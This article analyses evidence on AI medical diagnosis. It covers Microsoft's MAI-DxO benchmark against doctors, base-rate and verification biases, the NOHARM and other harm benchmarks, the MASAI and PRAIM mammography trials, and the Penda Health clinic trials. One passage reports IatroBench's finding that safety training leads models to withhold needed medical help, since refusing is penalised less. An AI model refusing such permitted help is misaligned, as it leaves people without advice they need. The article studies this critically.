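The AI system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as challenging the leading theory or vetoing wasteful tests. It diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. EconoTimes reports that doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On the emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Dividing the AI system's share of wrong diagnoses by the doctors' share gives a rate ratio like those for crashes.

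| Cases | AI system wrong | Doctors wrong | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, doctors without references | 17% | 78% | 0.22 |
| Hard, doctors with references | 17% | 64% | 0.27 |
| Emergency department | 20% | 53% | 0.38 |

Most of the advantage comes from the underlying language model. According to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt. Microsoft's panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost of each case by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, the panel barely improved on GPT-5 alone.

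### Hard cases and ordinary patients

The journal selects its cases for difficulty and teaching value. Outscoring doctors on these cases may be only weak evidence that an AI system would do better in a doctor's usual work, because a small deficit on common cases can outweigh a large advantage on rare ones.

Suppose 1 in 100 patients is as puzzling as the journal's cases, and doctors correctly diagnose 95% of the other patients while the AI system correctly diagnoses 94%. Using Microsoft's results for the hard cases, doctors would be right 94.4% of the time overall and the AI system 93.9%. The AI system's 47-point lead on hard cases wouldn't make up for being one point worse on the rest.

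The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary practice. The AI system's lead shrinks from 47 points to 33 but remains large, so its advantage isn't confined to medical puzzles. But neither figure measures how often it would wrongly diagnose disease in healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives.

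The way cases are selected can also make a test too easy. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), a critical article led from the company Atman Labs, describes a study in which an AI system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 primary care encounters. That figure covers only the cases in which the system passed a confidence threshold. Agreement was 87.0% in the cases below the threshold. The study also left out patients with several unrelated problems or a broad, uncertain list of possible diagnoses.

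If an AI system refers its doubtful cases to a doctor, researchers can reasonably report its accuracy on the cases it keeps. But they should then compare it with doctors on only those easier cases. The safety of the whole service also depends on what happens to the referred patients.

### From the test set to the waiting room

Even when a test set includes healthy people, the share who are sick is often far higher than in a clinic. Suppose an AI system detects an illness in 90% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and rules it out in 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows its results for 10,000 patients.

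| | Half are ill | 1 in 100 is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Positive results that are correct | 90% | 8% |

The share of positive results that are correct is called the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the clinic, the share of patients with a positive result who are ill is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. Eleven out of twelve are not ill, and some of them will have a biopsy or take a drug they don't need.

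Prevalence can also change which side looks more accurate, even if neither gets better or worse at diagnosis. Suppose doctors catch only 75% of the ill patients but correctly clear 99% of the others. In the test set, where half the patients are ill, the AI system is right about 90% of patients and the doctors about 87%. In the clinic, the AI system is still right about 90%, but the doctors are right about 98.8%, because nearly all the patients are healthy and the doctors raise few false alarms.

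This example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the clinic. They may change, because test sets often include only people with advanced disease and perfectly healthy people, while clinic patients also include people with early disease and people with similar symptoms from other causes.

### Patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed

Researchers can mark an answer right or wrong only if they know what the patient had. They often know this only for patients doctors investigated thoroughly, and those patients differ from the rest. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

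Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer. An AI system flags 60 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. All 150 flagged patients have a biopsy, but only a tenth of the others do. Those extra biopsies find 4 of the 40 missed cancers, bringing the number of confirmed cancers to 64. The AI system flagged 60 of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%, when it is really 60%. The biopsies also find no cancer in 171 patients, 90 of whom the AI system had flagged, so its specificity appears to be 47%, when it is really 90%.

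If doctors randomly choose which unflagged patients to biopsy, the researchers can correct the result by counting each of those patients ten times. The 4 missed cancers become 40, and the sensitivity returns to 60%. The correction fails if doctors pick the patients who worry them most, as they normally would. Researchers can avoid the problem by following every patient long enough to see who becomes ill, but this takes more time.

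The journal's cases all end in a published diagnosis, so they exclude patients whose illness nobody ever identified. Studies that use ordinary hospital records include more typical patients, but they also count the hospital's misdiagnoses as correct answers. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, for example, tests an AI system called MIRA on patients from a hospital database and treats the primary diagnosis in the records as correct. If the hospital missed a disease and MIRA found it, MIRA would be marked wrong, while a doctor who repeated the hospital's error would be marked right. Such errors can make an AI system look worse than it is.

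### Doctors without colleagues, time or a patient

In the 2025 version of Microsoft's study, 21 doctors from the United States and Britain gave 764 diagnoses on 56 of the cases. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. The researchers barred them from using search engines, since the answers were online, and asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. On average they were right 19.9% of the time, and the best doctor was right 41% of the time.

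In the 2026 results, lifting one of these restrictions by allowing textbooks and online references raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, which closed about a quarter of the gap with the AI system. Microsoft didn't test specialists or teams, so the effect of letting doctors consult each other is unknown. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team.

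The answer depends on who would otherwise treat the patient, just as a robotaxi's benchmark should depend on which driver it replaces. A generalist working alone is a fair comparison for a remote clinic with no specialist nearby, but too weak a comparison for a teaching hospital. Doctors who never use AI are also becoming less typical. A survey cited in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) found that 66% of American physicians use language models.

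Giving doctors and AI the same interface makes a test fair in one sense, but it doesn't recreate a doctor's normal work. The doctors in Microsoft's simulation typed questions into a chat window and couldn't see whether a patient was pale or struggling to breathe. The simulated patient also answered in clinical language and never forgot anything.

Real patients are much harder to interview. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public who worked through medical scenarios with one of three language models. Given the written scenario, the models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When people described the problem in their own words, the success rate was below 34.5%, and people with AI did no better than those without it. Newer models may ask better questions than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3. But given this drop, we can't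 assume that a high score on a well-written case will carry over to a conversation with a patient.

### Had the AI already read the cases?

A language model's training data may include a published case and its answer. The model could then reproduce a diagnosis that a doctor has to work out.

To check whether the models had memorized the cases, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent ones, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finished designing the system. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases, which is good evidence that the 2025 result didn't depend on memorization.

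That protection weakens as newer models replace the old ones. Microsoft's 2026 study also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, after the journal had published all 304 cases, so publication dates alone can't rule out that GPT-5.5 had seen them. Its results don't suggest that memorization helped it much, since Сизов reports that without Microsoft's panel, GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the hard cases, lower than the older GPT-5.

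Keeping some cases private gives longer-lasting protection. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their test cases and kept the rest private. They deliberately trained one model on the public cases and gave another the public answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the AI systems they evaluated showed that pattern.

A model can also benefit from training on text about a disease, even if that text didn't include the particular case. *Large Language Models for medical applications*, an editorial, describes a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 75 complex cases in which success depended more on how often a disease appeared in the medical literature than on how many people had it. Doctors learn from the literature too, so this isn't an unfair advantage. But if published cases overrepresent rare diseases that are often written about, a test built from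 them could overstate an AI system's diagnostic accuracy.

### A missed heart attack and a missed cold

Accuracy counts every wrong diagnosis equally. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 10 are having a heart attack and 90 have a cold. System A misses five of the heart attacks and gets everything else right, so it is 95% accurate. System B recognises every heart attack but mistakes 10 colds for some other minor infection, so it is 90% accurate. System A is far more dangerous despite its higher accuracy, because a missed heart attack can be fatal.

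A comparison described by Sivanathan and colleagues shows why researchers should score dangerous diseases separately. OpenAI's o1 model outscored doctors on real emergency cases at every stage, but it was not significantly better at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The overall score therefore can't establish that o1 was safer. The results don't prove that o1 and the doctors were equally safe either, because dangerous diagnoses are only part of the sample and a real difference could go undetected. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, adds that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

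A model can also reach the correct final diagnosis despite being poor at identifying alternatives. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a test of 21 language models with 29 standardised cases. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the other conditions that could explain the symptoms. Doctors use that list to decide which dangerous diseases to rule out while the diagnosis is still uncertain.

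### Net benefit

Decision-curve analysis takes account of the fact that a missed disease and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. It starts from the threshold probability, *p*, which is the chance of disease at which investigating a patient is just worthwhile. If doctors would investigate at a 2% risk but not below, they accept 49 unnecessary investigations to find one ill patient. The value of a diagnostic method for *n* patients is then

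net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first term counts the ill patients caught. The second subtracts the false alarms, each weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of finding one ill patient. At a threshold of 2%, that weight is 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 1/49.

For every 10,000 patients in the invented clinic where 1 in 100 patients is ill, the AI system catches 90 ill patients and raises 990 false alarms, while the doctors catch 75 and raise 99. The table gives the net benefit of each, and of investigating everybody, per 10,000 patients. Investigating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

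| Threshold | False alarms accepted per ill patient found | AI system | Doctors | Investigate everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 80 | 74 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 70 | 73 | −102 |
| 10% | 9 | −20 | 64 | −1,000 |

The AI system finds 15 more ill patients but raises 891 more false alarms, or about 59 for each extra patient found. It is the better choice if finding one more ill patient matters more than avoiding 59 false alarms. That might be true when the investigation is a blood test for a heart attack, but not when it is a risky biopsy. At a threshold of 10%, the AI system does more harm than investigating nobody.

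A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so readers can apply their own view of the harms. Researchers should fix the plausible range before they see the results, or they could choose the part of the curve where their system does better. The method is simplest for one disease and one decision. A chatbot that may suggest any of a hundred diseases needs a separate threshold for each, or a set of severity weights like those for crashes.

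Microsoft's hard cases don't allow this calculation because they include no healthy patients, so there are no false positives to count. They therefore can't show whether the AI system's extra correct diagnoses would be worth its false alarms.

### Measuring harmful advice

Wu and colleagues measure potential harm directly in their benchmark, NOHARM. They built it from real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to hide the patients' identities. The benchmark has 100 cases in 10 specialties, plus ten variants of each case with changes that shouldn't affect the advice.

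For each case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a particular scan or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale, for a total of 4,249 actions. Leaving out an action with a high score is an error of omission, and recommending one with a low score is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating.

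The main analysis covered 20 language models and four AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so checking only for dangerous statements would miss most of them. The search-based tools made the fewest errors.

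NOHARM also compared AI with 101 generalist doctors in a randomised study. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors scored higher when they were allowed AI, but still lower than leading models working alone. Many doctors left good suggestions from GPT-5.4 out of their plans, according to the transcripts.

This comparison with humans used a combined score, not the rate of severe harm. The score is the harmonic mean of two severity-weighted shares: the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, and the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the models stable, not because a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one. A higher score therefore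 suggests better and safer advice, but it doesn't measure how many fewer patients would be hurt.

The marking may also favour AI over doctors. An action counts as missing unless it is written in the plan, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A busy doctor might tell a patient when to come back without writing it down, while a language model easily produces long, explicit lists. Wu and colleagues tried to limit this by giving both sides nearly the same instructions, but they accept that both models and doctors may have treated such details as outside the task. They also warn that the harm rates don't estimate what happens in real clinics.

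*IatroBench* (2026) also measures harmful omissions, scoring each by how urgent the patient's situation is. It attributes them to safety training that may penalise a model for dangerous statements but hardly ever for withholding help. A model trained that way learns that refusing is less likely to be penalised, even when the person asking needs an answer.

Doctors' ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used five language models instead. They rated the answers that Ministral-14B, another, fairly small model, gave to 3,000 questions from three medical datasets. Each model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, lost privacy and unnecessary cost. An answer counted as "critical" if the median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. The share of critical answers was 13.4%, 9.0% and 2.9% in the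 three datasets.

These percentages can't support a claim that AI is safer than doctors, because no doctors answered the questions. They also can't be compared with NOHARM's percentages, which count only severe medical harm. Another weakness is that Ministral-14B was itself one of the five judges, although taking the median limits any one judge's influence. The analysis also left out 151 questions to which Ministral-14B gave an empty answer, even though getting no answer can harm someone who needs medical advice.

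### Why 764 diagnoses are not 764 independent results

The Poisson intervals for crashes assume independent events, but answers on a diagnostic test aren't independent. A good doctor tends to do well on many cases, and many doctors tend to get the same hard cases wrong. Treating every answer as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow.

For answers in equal groups, such as several versions of the same case, the effective number of independent answers is

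effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of answers in each group and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. A *ρ* of 0 means that answers within a group are no more alike than any others, and a *ρ* of 1 means that they are identical. NOHARM has 11 versions of each case, and Wu and colleagues found a correlation between 0.5 and 0.85. Its 1,100 tasks therefore carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones.

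The diagnoses by Microsoft's doctors are correlated, because each doctor saw about 36 cases and each case went to about 14 doctors. If the correlation were 0.05 between answers from the same doctor and 0.3 between different doctors' answers to the same case, the 764 diagnoses would provide about as much information as 116 independent ones. The margin of error around the doctors' score of 19.9% would then grow from about 3 percentage points to about 7. That is far too small to explain the 60-point gap between the doctors and the AI system, which scored 80%, but it could easily account for a five-point lead.

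Studies can reduce the problem by giving the same cases to every doctor and to the AI system, so that differences in difficulty affect both sides alike. The analysis should still treat the doctors and the cases as samples from larger groups, since readers want to know about other doctors and future patients. A mixed-effects model can do this by estimating how much scores vary between doctors and between cases, and widening the interval accordingly. Wu and colleagues used such a model for their 101 doctors.

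For the AI systems, they used a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 100 cases at random from the original 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the versions of each case together. It then recalculates the score. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the confidence interval.

No correction can make up for having too few doctors. If doctors' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of four doctors has a margin of error of at least 10 points, however many cases they read. The MIRA study had a group of four board-certified doctors and another of six with very mixed experience. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 orthopaedic doctors, which would cut that margin to about 3 points. But they all read the same 40 cases, so adding more doctors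 would not show how the result might change with different cases.

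## What do trials and clinics show about the safety of AI diagnosis?

Studies of real care can show whether patients come to less harm with AI, which tests on past cases can't. The strongest are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets care with AI and who gets the usual care. Sicker patients and more skilful doctors are then equally likely to be in either group, so differences in sickness or skill don't systematically favour one group, even if nobody has measured them. Reweighting a robotaxi benchmark, by contrast, corrects only for measured differences.

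Random assignment doesn't solve every problem. The groups can still differ by luck, especially if researchers assign a hundred doctors instead of a hundred thousand patients. Doctors who know they are using AI may work differently, and the outcome being measured may be a poor guide to harm. A trial also compares two ways of working, so its result applies to the AI system together with the people around it. The result is evidence only for the use tested, whether the AI replaces one of the people who read a scan, sorts scans so that some get more human attention than others, or advises a clinician who makes the decision.

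### Sweden's MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI mainly as a way to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in European screening. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to view only after reading the images themselves.

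*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the trial's closest measure of harmful misses.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
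|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives.

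The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read for, so they knew when they were using AI. Some of the gain may therefore have come from their taking extra care while testing a new tool. The gain also seems to have grown over time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI assistance in diagnosis, reports interim results for the first 80,033 women, in whom radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, an increase of about 20%. For the overall increase to reach 29%, the increase among the remaining quarter of the women must have been roughly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the system and came to trust it, though chance could also explain the change.

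### "Not worse" does not mean "safer"

In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole confidence interval lay below 1.2, the limit set by the researchers' 20% non-inferiority margin, so the trial showed non-inferiority. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. For every 100,000 women screened, the data are consistent with anything from about 62 fewer interval cancers with AI to 32 more.

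A 20% margin allows up to 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women at the control group's rate. A health service with too few radiologists might accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings, but a woman choosing between two clinics might not.

MASAI also passed narrowly. The published rates work out to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With 84 in the AI group, the upper limit would have been 1.21 and the trial would have missed its margin. With so few events, a system exactly as good as two radiologists would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. The test was therefore hard to pass without a result that favoured AI, which is to the system's credit, but even a trial of 106,000 women can establish little about an outcome this rare.

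Errors in carrying out a trial can make non-inferiority easier to show. If some patients in the AI group don't get AI, the two groups become more alike and the ratio moves towards 1, which can hide a real harm as well as a real benefit. In MASAI the effect was negligible, because software failures left only 342 women in the AI group without an AI reading.

Publicity for the trial overstated its results. AJMC (2026) cites a news release with the headline that AI-supported screening "results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers". Among the interval cancers, 38 in the AI group were larger than 20 mm, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of types with a poorer prognosis, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues report these figures only as description. A simple calculation puts the AI-to-control ratio for the poorer-prognosis cancers between about 0.5 and 1.1, so chance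 could explain either difference.

### When finding more cancer is not a benefit

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many missed cancers turn up later. With 338 cancers found and the control group's 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers, and the rest came from having fewer interval cancers.

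Extra detection helps a woman only if her cancer would otherwise have harmed her. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Because a biopsy confirms that the cancer is real, an overdiagnosed case counts as a successful detection, not a false positive.

In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Allowing for chance, the excess of 65 could be anywhere from about 10 to 120. Some of these extra cancers were early detections that would otherwise have come to light at the next screening, and others might never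 have come to light. If both groups then have the same screening for several rounds, the control group should catch up on the early detections but not on the cancers that would never have come to light.

The types of cancer give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. None of the extra in situ cancers of the milk ducts were low-grade, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis. However, the AI group also had 33 more grade I invasive cancers, which tend to grow slowly.

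An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it says suggests real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But a harmless tumour would usually be small and confined to the breast too. The evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers were worth finding, but it does not show how many were not.

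### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

Germany's PRAIM study is over four times the size of MASAI, but it was not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to read it with AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and it counted towards the AI group if at least one used the AI software. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

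The software tags mammograms "normal" when it rates them clearly unsuspicious, and a safety net warns radiologists who are about to pass one it rates highly suspicious. The "normal" tags were already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged mammograms with AI, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. The difficult mammograms, which contained most of the cancers, were therefore more likely to end up in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and changed their planned analysis because of it.

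The effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that AI makes no difference, and that radiologists find no cancers in tagged mammograms and 15 per 1,000 in the others.

| | Tagged normal | Not tagged | Cancers found | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read with AI | 8,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Read without AI | 2,000 | 6,000 | 90 | 11.3 |

AI appears to miss more than half of the cancers. To correct this, an analyst estimates each mammogram's propensity score, *p*, the probability that it would be read with AI. Here *p* is 0.8 for tagged mammograms and 0.4 for the others. Overlap weighting gives each mammogram read with AI a weight of 1 − *p* and each one read without AI a weight of *p*. Each group now contains the equivalent of 1,600 tagged and 2,400 untagged mammograms, with 9 cancers per 1,000.

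Eisemann and colleagues based their scores on whether the AI had tagged the mammogram as normal and which radiologists read it. Adjusting for these factors changed the results a great deal.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 18% more |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
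| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

After adjustment, the confidence interval for the increase in detection runs from 6% to 31%, and the interval for the change in recalls runs from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more. Without adjustment, AI appears to find slightly more cancers but cause many more recalls. The adjusted figures are more believable because the bias is well documented and the correction addresses it directly, but they depend on the statistical model in a way that MASAI's results do not.

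To test the model, the researchers also adjusted for age, breast density and screening round, and the increase in detection stayed at 17.6%. They also replaced AI with a placebo that should have no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. They concluded that no confounding remained, but the interval around that estimate runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so they could have missed a moderate bias. The model also treats all untagged mammograms as one category. If radiologists were especially likely to switch software for the most suspicious ones, some of the bias against AI would remain.

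Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. After adjustment, in situ cancers rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ. The 2025 results don't include interval cancers, so they can't show whether the extra detection prevented any later cancers.

### Passing the hard cases to people

In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, or about 1 in 5,800, compared with 1 in 160 across the whole study. The low rate shows that the AI can pick out mammograms unlikely to contain a cancer, but not that it reads them better than a radiologist would, because radiologists also make the fewest mistakes on these mammograms.

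Any system that keeps the easy cases and refers the hard ones can have an impressive error rate. Suppose a clinic has 9,000 easy cases and 1,000 hard ones. Doctors misdiagnose 1% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones. An AI system takes over the easy cases and misdiagnoses 1.5% of them.

| | Errors on easy cases | Errors on hard cases | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors see everybody | 90 | 200 | 290 | 2.9% |
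| AI takes the easy cases | 135 | 200 | 335 | 3.4% |

The system makes 50% more errors than doctors do on the same patients, so the clinic as a whole has become less safe. The company could still truthfully report that its system is wrong 1.5% of the time, about half the doctors' former rate of 2.9%. The doctors' error rate would rise to 20%, because only hard cases reach them.

Referral can still make care safer. If the doctors used the time they saved to reduce their error rate on hard cases from 20% to 15%, the total would fall to 285, slightly below the original 290. MASAI's results would include any such effect, because the trial compared everyone assigned to each group, whatever their risk score.

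### Has anyone tested AI without a clinician?

None of the studies described here left patients to AI alone. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman. The radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, the lead author, as saying that the results might justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

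Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read, and the AI group would still have had 17% more cancers found and 15% fewer recalls than the control group. But the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among the tagged mammograms would have been missed. The calculation uses existing data and assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they do now. If they knew that every mammogram reaching them was suspicious, they might recall more women.

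Replacing one of two readers is a smaller step. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system all assessed the same mammograms, which allowed combinations of readers to be compared on the same women. According to Eisemann and colleagues' summary, AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus meeting, where people made the final decision, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

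A British trial called EDITH will test replacement on a larger scale. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that it will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites, with AI in place of the second reader. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

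Some trials that use AI don't compare it with doctors. ScreenTrustMRI invited women whose mammogram looked clear to radiologists but had an AI risk score in the top 6.9%, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Researchers then randomly chose which of them also had an MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who did had over five times fewer "early detection failures". The AI had selected the women in both groups, so the difference measures the benefit of the MRI scan.

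### Better notes or healthier patients?

The best evidence on AI as an adviser comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year qualification, instead of a doctor. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the notes as the clinician writes them. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns, and red for serious ones, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

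Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics where clinicians had been randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which visits had involved AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

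Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Around 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Rated errors differ greatly from patient harm. The published figures imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of the patients reached by phone had not improved. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and some errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, may do no harm that a patient would notice within eight days. Patients can even prefer worse care. Of those who received inappropriate drugs, 7.9% sought help elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones.

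As in the NOHARM benchmark, the ratings also depended on what people wrote down. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Two raters of the same visit often disagreed. Their agreement on whether there was an error scored 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it can't easily explain the improvement, but longer notes could explain part of it.

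*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda's clinics that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients, and a panel of doctors judged each case.

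Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Randomly assigning 103 clinicians can easily leave imbalances like these.

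The notes again improved more clearly than the outcomes. The odds that reviewers judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI. The reviewers also examined the advice in 1,000 red alerts. They judged 92% of it mostly or definitely safe and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of these cases, so the trial tested advice that they often changed or ignored. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer ones to do better.

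Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the assistance "was safe", but warn that the trial can't show it to be as safe as usual care. They had set no non-inferiority margin for harm. There were 14 hospital admissions and deaths with AI and 17 without, and the odds of these outcomes with AI could have been anywhere from 70% lower to 94% higher.

### How many patients would a rare harm require?

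The Kenyan trial had enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but any real effect was probably smaller. Missed diagnoses that kill or disable people are much rarer than treatment failures. The table shows roughly how many patients, split into two equal groups, a trial would need to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement.

| Harm | Rate in usual care | To detect 50% fewer | To detect 20% fewer |
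|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, as at Penda | 2 in 100 | 4,600 | 35,000 |
| Interval cancer, as in MASAI | 1.76 in 1,000 | 53,000 | 400,000 |
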